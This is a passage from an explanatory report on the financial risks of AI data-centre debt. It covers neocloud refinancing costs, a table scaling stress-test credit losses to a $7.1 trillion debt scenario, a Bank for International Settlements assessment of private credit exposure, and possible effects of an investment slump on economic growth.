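If lenders lose confidence in a neocloud, it may have to refinance its debt at a much higher interest rate. A neocloud that borrowed $1 billion at 9.675 percent, as CoreWeave did in June, and had to replace that debt at the 17.9 percent that CoreWeave's bonds yielded in November would pay about $82 million more in interest each year. It might have to default even if it had kept all of its customers. Nvidia's revenue guarantee would help it refinance only if the guarantee lasted longer than the old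 loan. A six-year guarantee supporting a six-year loan would end when the loan came due, so it would not protect a new lender.

If debt grew to the $7.1 trillion in SemiAnalysis's forecast, the losses in Hepp's stress test would grow at least in proportion. The table applies Hepp's loss rates and again assumes that no hyperscaler defaults. The last column assumes that hyperscalers add only the $1.5 trillion that JPMorgan thinks they could carry without obvious strain, so riskier borrowers owe the rest.

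| | Hepp's map | $7.1 trillion, same mix | $7.1 trillion, riskier mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds | $0.5 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| All other AI debt | $0.5 trillion | $3.6 trillion | $5.1 trillion |
| Credit losses | $60–140 billion | $400–930 billion | $560 billion–$1.3 trillion |

Losses of that size could not stay mainly with private credit funds, whose assets total about $2.2 trillion. For the debt to reach $7.1 trillion, banks and traditional insurers would have had to lend much more, and they would probably have accepted riskier positions. Loss rates could also be higher than in Hepp's test, because lenders would be trying to sell many more used chips at once. But GPU loans that borrowers repay quickly would shrink before a slump arrived, and suppliers' guarantees would move some losses from lenders to the suppliers' shareholders.

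At the start of 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, judged that the risks of AI debt to financial stability "appear moderate". They found that AI loans made up about 5 percent of the average private credit fund's lending, so a fund that lost half of that money would lose about 2.5 percent of its total lending. They expected private credit to AI companies to grow from just over $200 billion to between $300 billion and $600 billion by 2030.

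Aldasoro and colleagues were less comfortable with how lenders priced the risk. Private credit funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers. But share prices implied that AI companies would earn exceptional profits. They concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits.

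A slump could also hurt people who hold no AI debt. When earlier investment booms ended, economic growth slowed by more than 1 percentage point on average, and the largest slowdown followed the American technology boom of the 1990s. Aldasoro and colleagues found the AI boom's modest size somewhat reassuring, at about 1 percent of American GDP in mid-2025. By September 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh was projecting that the buildout would average 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032, about 50 percent more than the railroad boom. If it continues at that pace, lenders will face a much larger market than the one Aldasoro and colleagues assessed in January.
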